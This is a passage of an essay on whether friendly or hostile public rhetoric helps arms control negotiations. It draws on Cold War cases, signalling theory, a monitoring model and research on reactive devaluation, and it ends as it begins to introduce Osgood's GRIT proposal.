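# Conciliatory and confrontational rhetoric in arms control negotiations

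## What tone is and why its effects are hard to measure

Arms control means limits on weapons, or on their testing, deployment and use, that rival states agree on or match step by step. Officials and scholars have long disagreed about whether leaders who pursue such limits bring an agreement closer by speaking gently or harshly about each other in public. There are historical examples to support both views. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union the "evil empire" and spent years condemning it, and in December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, as Vaynman recounts in *Enemies in Agreement*.

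Specialists adopted the phrase "arms control" in the early 1950s because they found the older word, "disarmament", imprecise and utopian, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Most of them wanted to make nuclear deterrence work better rather than abolish weapons. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely accepted definition, which covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. The definition therefore assumes that the parties may be enemies. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including some that victors imposed on the defeated.

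Tone is how friendly or hostile a statement is toward the other side. Posture is the overall stance that a side's statements and actions present over a period, so a missile deployment is part of posture, while an insult is part of both tone and posture. Conciliatory words or acts recognise the rival's interests or offer restraint, and confrontational ones condemn, pressure or threaten the rival. A threat is a statement that a penalty will follow if the other side does not comply, and an assurance is a promise that the penalty will not follow if it does. A diplomat can make a threat politely, and an angry speech may contain no threat.

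### Tone and terms

Terms are what a side offers or demands, and they can change independently of tone. In *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, Nogee (1960) reviewed the disarmament talks since 1945 and found that both superpowers paired attractive proposals with a "joker", a condition that the other was bound to refuse. In May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted almost exactly the troop ceilings that Western governments had proposed: 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. But it made the offer conditional on every state closing its foreign bases, which in practice meant dissolving NATO. In 1957, the United States accepted "in principle" a Soviet proposal for an internationally supervised test ban, but asked in return for a controlled halt to the production of bomb fuel, although it knew that Moscow objected to such controls.

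Anyone who recorded only the tone of these replies would have counted two conciliatory moves. But Nogee infers motive from outcome, and he allows that some jokers may have been bargaining chips or left over from arguments inside each government.

### Who is listening

A public statement reaches at least four audiences. The rival tries to infer the speaker's intentions. The speaker's own public and legislature want to know whether their leader is strong, and sometimes whether he is reckless. Allies worry that he will bargain away their protection, and third countries decide whom to blame for a deadlock. Nogee thought most disarmament speeches at the United Nations were aimed more at outside opinion than at the delegates.

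A speaker cannot address one of these audiences without the others hearing. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) gives the example of President Richard Nixon's November 1969 speech asking Americans to support his policy in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese heard it too, and accused him of undermining the secret peace talks then under way. A rival can also misjudge which audience a signal is meant for. When Nixon's administration put American forces on global alert during the Middle East war of October 1973, it meant to show Moscow its resolve, but many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

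Private statements avoid some of this confusion. In October 1961, while their governments were trading hard words over Berlin, Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their secret letters could be "free from the polemics" of the Cold War, though the public debate would continue. The two men were therefore using one tone in public and another in private, and a historian who had only the speeches would have known only the public one.

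Whether words change the listener's mind depends partly on what the speaker gives up or risks by saying them. Cheap talk is a statement that involves no sacrifice or risk, so sincere and insincere speakers can make it equally easily. A costly signal is a statement or act that requires more sacrifice or risk than an insincere speaker would accept, such as destroying missiles or making a pledge that voters will punish the leader for breaking. Much friendly and hostile phrasing is cheap talk.

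### The deterrence model and the spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave two explanations of how rivals come to fight, and discussed them again in *War and Misperception* (1988). The two explanations lead to opposite advice about tone.

In the deterrence model, the danger is an aggressive state that underestimates how willing others are to resist it. Its opponents make this worse when they offer compromises that it takes for weakness. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, the aggressor believes that it frightened the other side into conceding, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the conceding state finally issues a real warning, the aggressor no longer believes it and goes too far. A government that sees its situation this way should sound firm from the start.

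In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each wrongly sees the other as a threat. One makes threats to protect itself, and the other, frightened or angry, arms or widens its aims. The first state takes this as proof that its threats were too mild and makes stronger ones. This happens partly because governments think their own good intentions are obvious. As American troops approached the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of a defensive Chinese intervention because he thought China understood that the United States was no threat to it, but China did intervene. Under this model, states should conciliate and avoid language that a nervous rival could read as a plan of attack.

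Jervis wrote that people who argue about these views mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants, not about theories of politics. Conciliatory language invites demands from a rival that knows it is an aggressor, while confrontational language further frightens one that is already afraid. The handout adds a troublesome mixed case, a state that behaves aggressively without seeing itself as an aggressor, and suggests that conciliation may be safer there. Governments find intentions so hard to read that British officials often discussed simply asking Hitler what he wanted, and the Americans did ask Stalin.

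Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, describes the United States as a power that wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals as powers that want to overturn it, and concludes that meaningful arms control between them is impossible. If he is right about the rivals, a more conciliatory tone would achieve nothing, but his conclusion depends on that assumption about their intentions.

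In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes another kind of spiral, in which a state knows that its weapons frighten its neighbour but builds them anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. It expects the neighbour's hostile response. Reassurance would not stop this spiral, because neither side has misunderstood anything that a speech could correct.

Jervis recommended a policy that would not fail disastrously if policymakers misjudged the other side's intentions. It would combine firmness and threats with reassurance and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admitted that neither governments nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

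### Five outcomes that tone might affect

A friendly tone might help talks to open, help the negotiators reach agreement, help a legislature to ratify the result, encourage the parties to comply, or make the agreement last longer. A phrase that helps with one of these can harm another, so there is no single answer to whether a friendly tone works.

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that looks too eager to open talks may convince its rival that it will make concessions elsewhere to get them. His example is the hotline between Washington and Beijing. The more Americans stress its importance, the more China can show resolve by not answering.

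Ongoing talks are also weak evidence that agreement is near. By 1960 the great powers had negotiated about disarmament almost continuously for about fifteen years, during what Nogee called the greatest arms race known to man. Maurer (2018) warns in *The Purposes of Arms Control* against treating negotiations as a sign of cooperation, since states often use them to seek military advantage. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain used naval talks to hold Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of their own.

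Signing a treaty does not guarantee its ratification either. President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it.

A treaty's duration is easy to confuse with compliance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Whether or not this is fair as a general charge, a researcher who judged the effect of tone by how many years a treaty survived would count such silence as a success, even if one party had been cheating throughout.

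### The problem of inference

If friendly speeches often come shortly before treaties, the speeches may have helped, but leaders may also have started speaking kindly because they had already decided to seek a treaty. Hostile rhetoric calls for the same caution. Threats between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s until the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thought the worsening exchanges mostly revealed an existing conflict rather than a spiral. In his account, Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its domination of China, and the United States would fight rather than accept that domination.

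Governments also change their actions along with their rhetoric. Kennedy's 1963 speech also announced a halt to American tests in the atmosphere. Before the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union got a new leader, the United States narrowed its demands for inspection, and Reagan's position at home weakened. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos about Reagan's declining popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in that year's elections. Vaynman argues that such domestic upheaval can make a deal possible by making a rival harder to predict. A government that is 90 percent sure its enemy will cheat will not sign a deal. If upheaval in the enemy's politics brings that figure nearer to 50 percent, a deal with strict monitoring may be worth the risk. Vaynman concedes that precise accounts of Soviet thinking on this are scarce, but if she is right, the change in American politics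 mattered more to Soviet leaders than Reagan's rhetoric did.

Failed overtures are also hard to study because they leave little record. Jervis observed that threatening acts are dramatic, while cooperative ones can seem like non-events. American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw threatening motives behind Khrushchev's troop cuts of the same period. A conciliatory gesture that nobody answers produces no treaty, and histories of treaties seldom cover it. Someone who works backward from successful agreements will therefore overestimate how effective conciliation was, and will also miss the years of harsh talk that produced no agreement.

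Min makes a related complaint that formal models and selected case histories leave room for cherry-picking in the study of diplomatic signals. To address this, he and Katagiri ran statistical text analysis on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that material actions influenced White House judgments of Soviet resolve more than any words did. This evidence is far stronger than a handful of anecdotes, but it covers only one crisis as seen from Washington, and it measures how determined the Soviets looked rather than whether anyone signed an arms control agreement.

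### Monitoring as a rival explanation

Some explanations of arms control give tone no role. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system, an interest they shared whatever they said about each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the most fully developed of these explanations in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why states keep paying for arms races (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on militaries in 2016) when a deal could leave both sides with the same balance at less cost.

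Their model has two states. One could arm in secret. The other could attack or arm in response, or could offer a more generous settlement in exchange for restraint. Trying to arm costs the first state *k* and succeeds within a given period with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to it than being caught and punished. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be what the two states together save by having a deal, and *δ*, a number below one, the discount on future gains. The first state will keep the deal only if

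*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises *τ*, so for any given temptation there is a minimum level of monitoring that makes a deal hold.

Spies and satellites sometimes reveal enough to show whether a state is complying. When they do not, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn which bases are poorly defended or how little ammunition is in store. If they learn enough, their own government will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping its word. A deal is therefore possible only if a state can be open enough for cheating to be detected without giving the other side a reason to break the deal, however much money it would save. In the model, if inspections revealed only the forbidden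 weapons, states would always reach a deal, even when strongly tempted to cheat.

The theory fits some otherwise puzzling contrasts. Between the wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but not aircraft or armies. Limiting those would have required inspections, which Britain refused for fear of exposing what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A proposed freeze on nuclear arms failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and security service because he feared the information they gathered would reach the Americans who were trying to overthrow him. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

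Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the failure to stop those races came from fear of inspection, and they chose their cases rather than sampling them.

No term in the inequality stands for goodwill. Words could still matter by changing how dangerous leaders *believe* inspection to be. That belief was what mattered in the historical cases, and it must depend partly on what leaders expect the rival to do with the information. Coe and Vaynman describe such a change of belief before the 1987 treaty. By their account, Soviet political leaders concluded that their own generals had been covering up bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and so decided that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening it.

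## When a rival believes conciliatory words

A government that hears a rival speak warmly has to judge how likely the rival is to mean it. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.3 that the rival is sincere, in the sense that it wants a limit on arms and would keep to one. The rival's leader then gives a friendly speech. Sincere rivals give such speeches 90 percent of the time, but insincere ones give them 80 percent of the time, because friendliness is cheap and looks good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the new probability of sincerity:

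(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The speech has hardly moved the analyst. Now suppose that the rival does something expensive instead, such as scrapping modern tanks, and that sincere rivals do this 70 percent of the time and insincere ones 10 percent:

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.28 = 0.75

With these illustrative rates, sincere rivals speak warmly more often than they scrap tanks. But scrapping tanks is much better evidence of sincerity, because sincere rivals do it seven times as often as insincere ones.

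By the same arithmetic, the probability that the rival is sincere falls from 0.3 to about 0.18 if its leader stays cold, so warm words may be worth saying because their absence would cause alarm. If the analyst cannot check whether the tanks are gone, the only evidence is an announcement. If insincere rivals would make that announcement 60 percent of the time, the probability rises to 0.33, no higher than after the speech. An analyst who starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.27 even after a verified step. Two officials who start from different probabilities can therefore see the same act, reason equally well, and still disagree about whether the rival is probably lying.

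In a chapter of *Declaratory Diplomacy* (Krepon, Drezin and Newbill, 1999), a Stimson Center volume, the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson studied what made conciliatory statements between the United States and the Soviet Union believable. She found that each side tended to believe the other when it announced a specific action that outsiders could check. When a leader merely professed peace, the other side asked for "deeds, not words". Joint promises to observe general norms often made relations worse. But she allowed that a leader could improve relations with words alone by recognising the rival as a legitimate partner, admitting fault or naming a shared interest in avoiding war.

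Larson knew how her cases had turned out, and the volume's editors had looked for declarations that eased tensions. Her cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often declarations succeed, but they are detailed enough to test her explanation.

### Soviet offers in the 1950s

Stalin died in March 1953, and within days his successor as premier, Georgi Malenkov, announced that the Soviet Union and the United States could settle any dispute between them peacefully. President Dwight Eisenhower replied in April by naming the deeds he wanted to see. One of them was a treaty to restore Austria's independence, which the wartime allies had discussed in more than 250 sessions. In February 1955 the Soviets promised to sign it, and in May they did. Eisenhower then agreed to the first summit of the Cold War, held in Geneva that July.

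On 10 May 1955, five days before the Austrian signing, the Soviet Union published the disarmament proposal that contained the Western troop ceilings and the condition about foreign bases. The Soviets also offered to admit a permanent staff of international inspectors and to set up control posts at major junctions to watch for troop movements. American officials took this for propaganda and thought any agreement with Moscow too risky. In September their delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every earlier American position, including Washington's acceptance of the Anglo-French plan that the Soviets had moved toward.

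The officials had reasons for suspicion. In 1948 the Soviets had called for the great powers to cut their forces by a third but refused to reveal the size of their own. In 1955 they published their offer without consulting Washington, which broke the talks' secrecy rule. Even so, Larson cites later evidence that Soviet leaders meant the proposal as a basis for negotiation. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington, also classes the American assessment as incorrect. Nogee, however, thought the condition about bases made the offer impossible to accept. These judgments are compatible, since a government can sincerely want to bargain and still open with terms the other side will refuse.

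The Austrian treaty is harder to reconcile with the theory. It was specific and easy to check, and Eisenhower had asked for it. Larson believes it helped convince many Americans that Soviet policy was becoming less belligerent. Bowen, however, lists the official assessment of the treaty as another American error, which fits Jervis's observation that American statesmen drew few conclusions from it. So the treaty got the Soviets a summit but did not change what officials thought of their intentions.

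Bowen explains such cases by arguing that officials believe a reassuring signal when the leader who sends it has visibly risked his own position by going against the military or some other powerful group at home, not just when the state has made a sacrifice. Malenkov took such a risk in March 1954, when he said that a new world war would mean the "end of civilization". Western analysts welcomed this as a sign that he accepted mutual deterrence. His colleagues accused him of heresy, since Soviet doctrine held that only capitalism would perish. He retracted the statement within weeks and lost the premiership the following February. His words were evidence only of his own views, so a listener who concluded that the Soviet government had changed its mind would have been wrong, at least about its public position.

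The closest comparison in Larson's study is between two announcements that the Soviet government made less than three months apart in 1958. On 6 January Nikita Khrushchev, the dominant Soviet leader, said that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 300,000, including 41,000 troops in East Germany and 17,000 in Hungary. The State Department scoffed at the announcement because Western intelligence could not tell whether he had carried out the cuts. On 31 March the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear testing and called on Britain and the United States to do the same. The Soviets had not yet tested underground, so the Americans could monitor compliance without entering the country.

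This time Eisenhower responded. He proposed that technical experts from both sides design a control system, and they met that summer. He then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would begin. After a rush of final tests, the three nuclear powers stopped. Their moratorium lasted nearly three years without a treaty, until Khrushchev broke it at the end of August 1961 with a series of very large explosions in the atmosphere. The United States resumed atmospheric testing the following April.

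The two announcements differed in more than verification. Eisenhower already regarded testing as a possible health hazard and a public relations disaster, and people in America and Western Europe were increasingly worried about it, whereas nobody in the West was pressing him to match a Soviet troop cut. The moratorium also did little for trust in general, since Eisenhower still would not agree to the summit that Khrushchev wanted. The Americans seem to have believed the Soviets about the testing halt, which they could check, but about little else.

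### The Basic Principles of 1972

In January 1972 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, suggested that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sign a declaration of principles at their coming summit. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, negotiated the declaration without telling the State Department, while the Soviet Foreign Ministry worked closely on the Soviet text. On 29 May the two leaders signed the Basic Principles of Relations. Its twelve points included promises to conduct relations on the basis of "peaceful coexistence", to avoid military confrontations and not to seek unilateral advantage over each other.

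Soviet officials used "peaceful coexistence" to mean relaxed relations between governments while the class struggle continued between societies, which left Moscow free to arm revolutionary movements in Asia and Africa. Nixon had told Kissinger to insist on a single standard of conduct that would rule this out, but Kissinger ignored him. Larson suspects that the State Department would have noticed the problem if Kissinger had consulted it. The two governments also did not agree on what counted as seeking an advantage, or arrange any meetings to discuss it. Brezhnev told Nixon that he considered the declaration more important than the agreements limiting nuclear weapons. Kissinger told reporters that it described an "aspiration and an attitude", but also that it marked a change from "rigid hostility" to restraint.

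After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, American conservatives complained that Moscow had broken the spirit of the declaration by not warning Washington, although Kissinger thought it unrealistic to expect a warning. The Soviets had grounds for complaint too. Kissinger was trying to pull Egypt away from them, which looked very much like seeking unilateral advantage, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the war despite having promised not to threaten force.

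Larson does not think vague drafting caused any of this. After 1975 the Soviet Union had little reason to restrain itself in Africa, partly because Congress had tied the trade benefits Moscow expected to public assurances about Jewish emigration. She concludes that the Soviet Union would probably have sent arms and advisers even if the declaration had expressly forbidden it. The declaration did harm by raising expectations. Its negotiators knew that the two sides read the terms differently, but the public did not, and many Americans came to regard all of détente as a fraud.

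Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements on missiles and missile defences three days before the Basic Principles, at the same summit. Bowen lists the American reading of Soviet intentions as correct for SALT I and incorrect for the Basic Principles. The tone and the leaders were the same for both, so tone cannot explain the difference. SALT I, unlike the Basic Principles, set numerical limits that satellites could monitor. It also dealt with a problem on which the two sides' interests overlapped more than they did in Africa or the Middle East.

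### Gorbachev's test halt and abolition plan

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and issued more public declarations than any Soviet leader since Khrushchev. On 30 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States did the same. The halt lasted eighteen months. Like the 1958 suspension, it was a specific action. The Reagan administration did not claim that the Soviets were secretly testing, but it still dismissed the halt.

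American officials said that the Soviets had hurried through a series of tests beforehand and did not need to test again for a while. If so, an insincere government could easily have made the same gesture, and verifying the halt would reveal little about Soviet intentions. In the terms of the worked example, if sincere rivals halt testing 70 percent of the time and insincere ones 50 percent, a halt would raise the probability that a rival is sincere from 0.3 to only about 0.38. Public pressure was also weaker than in 1958, perhaps because people did not think underground tests endangered their health. The moratorium won some support in Congress for a complete test ban but made little difference to the administration's view of Moscow.

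In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. The two superpowers would begin by halving their long-range arsenals and removing medium-range missiles from Europe, and Britain, France and China would join from 1990. He sent Reagan the plan on 14 January and made it public the next day, before Reagan could answer.

Gorbachev always believed that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda, but the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), a collection of declassified American papers, shows that American officials were divided. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda". Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger thought its purpose was to kill the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to build missile defences in space. But Reagan wrote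 in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". He wanted to accept the goal and start work on the details, reasoning that if the offer was a stunt, the Soviets would soon reveal it. Secretary of State George Shultz also took the plan seriously.

The people behind the offer wanted different things, so there is no single answer to whether it was sincere. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, the military officers and diplomats who drafted it thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and expected to gain a strong negotiating position and good publicity. Gorbachev thought Reagan might accept. By adopting his generals' own draft, he also committed them to deep cuts they had not expected to make. A simple model that treats each government as either sincere or insincere leaves out this kind of manoeuvre.

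Opponents of Gorbachev's January plan could have believed he was sincere and still rejected it. Most officials in the State and Defense Departments thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous, since the Soviet bloc had larger conventional forces in Europe. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, strongly opposed any plan that would remove American nuclear protection. Reagan's reply of 22 February took up only the part about medium-range missiles, which became the subject of the treaty he and Gorbachev signed in 1987. The Archive's editors credit the January plan with starting both sides toward that treaty. The documents partly support this view, since the plan set off a review of American policy, but Soviet concessions on inspection and on the missiles themselves came later.

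### Reactive devaluation

In *The "Reactive Devaluation" Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (1991), the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues used a plan much like Gorbachev's to test how much people's view of an offer depends on who they think made it. They stopped pedestrians in the United States and outlined a proposal to halve long-range nuclear weapons at once and make further cuts over the following years. They told some people that the proposal was Reagan's, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and others that it was Gorbachev's. Ninety percent of those who thought it was Reagan's judged it favourably, compared with 80 percent of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44 percent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. The researchers used the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary has made it.

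The pedestrians may have been reasoning sensibly, since someone who knows little about missiles might suppose that a plan Gorbachev likes is good for the Soviet Union. In another of the group's studies, students who wanted their university to sell its investments in South Africa thought less of a compromise when they believed the university was about to adopt it. This suggests that offering a compromise can itself make it less appealing, although the students may also have inferred that the university was choosing the option that required the least of it.

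*Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), by Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross, found the same pattern in a later conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli negotiating proposal less favourably when told it was Palestinian. This is useful support because the participants were marking down their own government's position. But these studies tested members of the public and students rather than officials with advisers and intelligence reports. Reagan knew who had sent the real abolition plan and liked it because it matched something he already wanted.

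### The troop cuts of December 1988

At a summit in Moscow in May 1988, Gorbachev asked Reagan to sign a statement endorsing peaceful coexistence, the equality of states, non-interference and each country's freedom to choose its own system. Reagan saw nothing wrong with it, but the language reminded his advisers of 1972. They warned that "peaceful coexistence" was code for a truce between governments while the class struggle continued, and that freedom of choice might mean freedom to choose communism. Reagan refused to sign. Larson thinks that by then Gorbachev meant the words much as Americans would have wanted him to, and that the advisers were judging him by the experience of 1972.

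In December Gorbachev put many of the same principles into a speech at the United Nations. He said that freedom of choice allowed no exceptions and that states should not use or threaten force. He announced that within two years the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 5,000 tanks from Central Europe, about half of the Soviet tanks in those allied states. It would also withdraw assault troops and river-crossing equipment, which an army needs more for invasion than for defence.

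Gorbachev used nearly the same words in both episodes, a little over six months apart, and the large difference in their reception is the best evidence in Larson's study that deeds matter. She doubts that the speech would have had much effect in the West without the cuts, and Gorbachev later wrote that people would believe the Soviets only if they "translated our intentions into deeds". Other conditions had also changed. In September Gorbachev had demoted several conservatives in the leadership, which may have made his promises look easier to keep. He also had an economic motive, since the Soviet leadership had learned that the budget deficit was worse than it had thought and that consumer goods were short.

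With half of those tanks gone and no bridging equipment, Soviet forces in Central Europe were less able to launch a surprise attack, whatever anyone in Moscow intended. The cuts were therefore useful to a rival even if the economic motive weakened them as a signal, since an insincere government that was short of money might also cut its army. A promise not to attack gives a rival no such protection if it is false.

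Larson also gives weight to Gorbachev's admission that past Soviet policy had been wrong. She argues that American leaders could not dismiss it as propaganda because it put his prestige and his country's at risk. That is plausible, and it fits Bowen's theory about leaders who take political risks. But Gorbachev made the admission and announced the cuts in the same speech, so the case cannot show what effect the admission would have had alone.

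### Argentina and Brazil, India and Pakistan

Two other chapters of the Stimson volume cover pairs of neighbours whose leaders made many friendly declarations, with very different results. In November 1985 the new civilian presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, met on their common border and issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had a secretive nuclear programme involving its armed forces. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The following April Sarney took Alfonsín to a Brazilian plant that the navy controlled, and the two presidents issued a joint statement at each visit. In 1990 their successors renounced nuclear weapons, and since July 1992 inspectors from the two countries have checked each other's nuclear sites through a joint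 agency.

Paulo Wrobel, who wrote the chapter, believes the declarations helped the presidents win public support and isolate officers and officials who opposed openness. Each declaration also came with access to something that had been secret. But this was a fairly easy case. Wrobel describes the two countries as rivals rather than enemies. In 1979 they had settled their worst dispute, over the waters of the Paraná River, and Brazil had supported Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands during the 1982 war. Both presidents wanted to bring their armed forces under control, and both countries wanted to buy foreign technology that suppliers had denied them.

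India and Pakistan have made each other similar promises with little effect. In 1948 they agreed to urge their media to avoid hostile propaganda. They renewed the promise in 1966 and 1972 and took it up again in 1990, but P.R. Chari, in his chapter on South Asia, describes violations as the norm. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, proposed a non-aggression pact in 1981, just as Pakistan was buying arms from the United States. India had been offering a "no-war pact" since 1949, but it answered with seven principles that any pact must include, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi said, "You can't talk of peace and prepare for war." Both governments made their offers through the press, and Chari found no sign that either tried to pursue them in private. In March 1998 Pakistan's prime minister sent his new Indian counterpart a warm public letter of congratulation, and on the same day his foreign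 ministry called India a "terrorist state".

The most durable agreement Chari examines is the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers that irrigate India and Pakistan. The World Bank brokered it over eight years of often bitter bargaining, and leaders made no notable public statements to prepare for it. Although the treaty does not concern weapons, it survived two wars and shows that the two governments could make and keep a detailed agreement without friendly rhetoric.

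Krepon and colleagues concluded that leaders should join their words to symbols and to actions that the other side can verify. They cited Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's trip to Lahore in February 1999, when he visited the site associated with Pakistan's founding demand, as a recent example of good symbolism. Their volume is dated April 1999, and in May Indian troops began fighting Pakistani forces that had crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir. The visit was politically risky for a Hindu nationalist leader, but India learned nothing from it about what the Pakistani army was doing.

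### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

The best test of Larson's claim that some statements work unaided is the joint statement from the Geneva summit in November 1985. In it, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and added that neither side would seek military superiority. Gorbachev had proposed the idea in a letter that September. Before the summit, Soviet officials told Gorbachev that a statement of this kind was the most he could hope for.

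Soviet leaders had been badly frightened in the years before the 1985 Geneva summit. In 1981 the KGB told its officers in NATO capitals to watch for preparations for an attack. In 1982 the press obtained a Pentagon planning document that committed the United States to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons so realistically that Moscow put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, doubted that Reagan had really given up on superiority. Yet he told a retired American general that the summit's one real achievement was Reagan's acceptance of the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

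Americans made much less of the sentence. Officials regarded it as "atmospherics", and the press gave it little attention. Reagan had already used it in three speeches, the first in Tokyo on 11 November 1983, the last day of the NATO exercise. In January 1987, Weinberger was still saying that the Soviets believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Larson attributes the sentence's surprising importance to what Gorbachev did next. In 1986 the Soviet military began to rewrite its doctrine around preventing war rather than winning one, and the troop cuts followed from that. Her claim therefore holds for the Soviets, who were afraid, but the Americans changed their minds only when they saw forces moving, and even then belatedly.

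A long period of nuclear arms reductions followed the Geneva sentence. According to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the two countries' combined stockpile fell from a peak of about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018. Treaties, inspections and the collapse of the Soviet Union also occurred during this period, so the decline cannot be attributed to the sentence alone.

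In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also stated a "desire to work with all states" toward disarmament, with a world free of nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, but announced no cuts. The following month Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto heightened alert. By 2022 the sentence about nuclear war was so familiar that a government would have attracted attention mainly by refusing to sign it, so the signatures were very weak evidence of their intentions.

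Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin repeated the sentence on 19 November 2026, after an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. In a short "declaration toward peace" they added that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, had expired earlier that year, and China was rapidly enlarging its arsenal.

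Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He points out that the 2022 statement went further on disarmament. Since 2010, the five powers have had a formal dialogue like the one promised, and it has produced no tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and to stop adding warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

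Trump's own account was modest. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear...* (2026), he told Reuters on the flight home that he loved the concept of such a deal and that Xi agreed with him. But Trump also said it was "hard to do psychologically" for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half of them, and that he would keep raising the subject.

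A more sympathetic reading than Kimball's would start from the low expectations for the summit. Höller (2026), in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, reported two days before the summit that the American push for nuclear talks had surprised many observers and that the prospects were low. China has been reluctant to discuss its arsenal while it is still catching up, so Xi's signature under a promise of three-way dialogue could be a concession, though a small one, since China had already been attending the five-power talks for sixteen years. When Kimball wrote in the December issue of his association's journal, none of the three governments had begun negotiating with either of the others.

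## Conciliation in small reciprocated steps: the 1963 test ban

A government may know that deeds persuade a rival better than words and still hesitate to make the first concession, because the rival might offer nothing in return. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way round this problem in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT, and described it as "an arms race in reverse".

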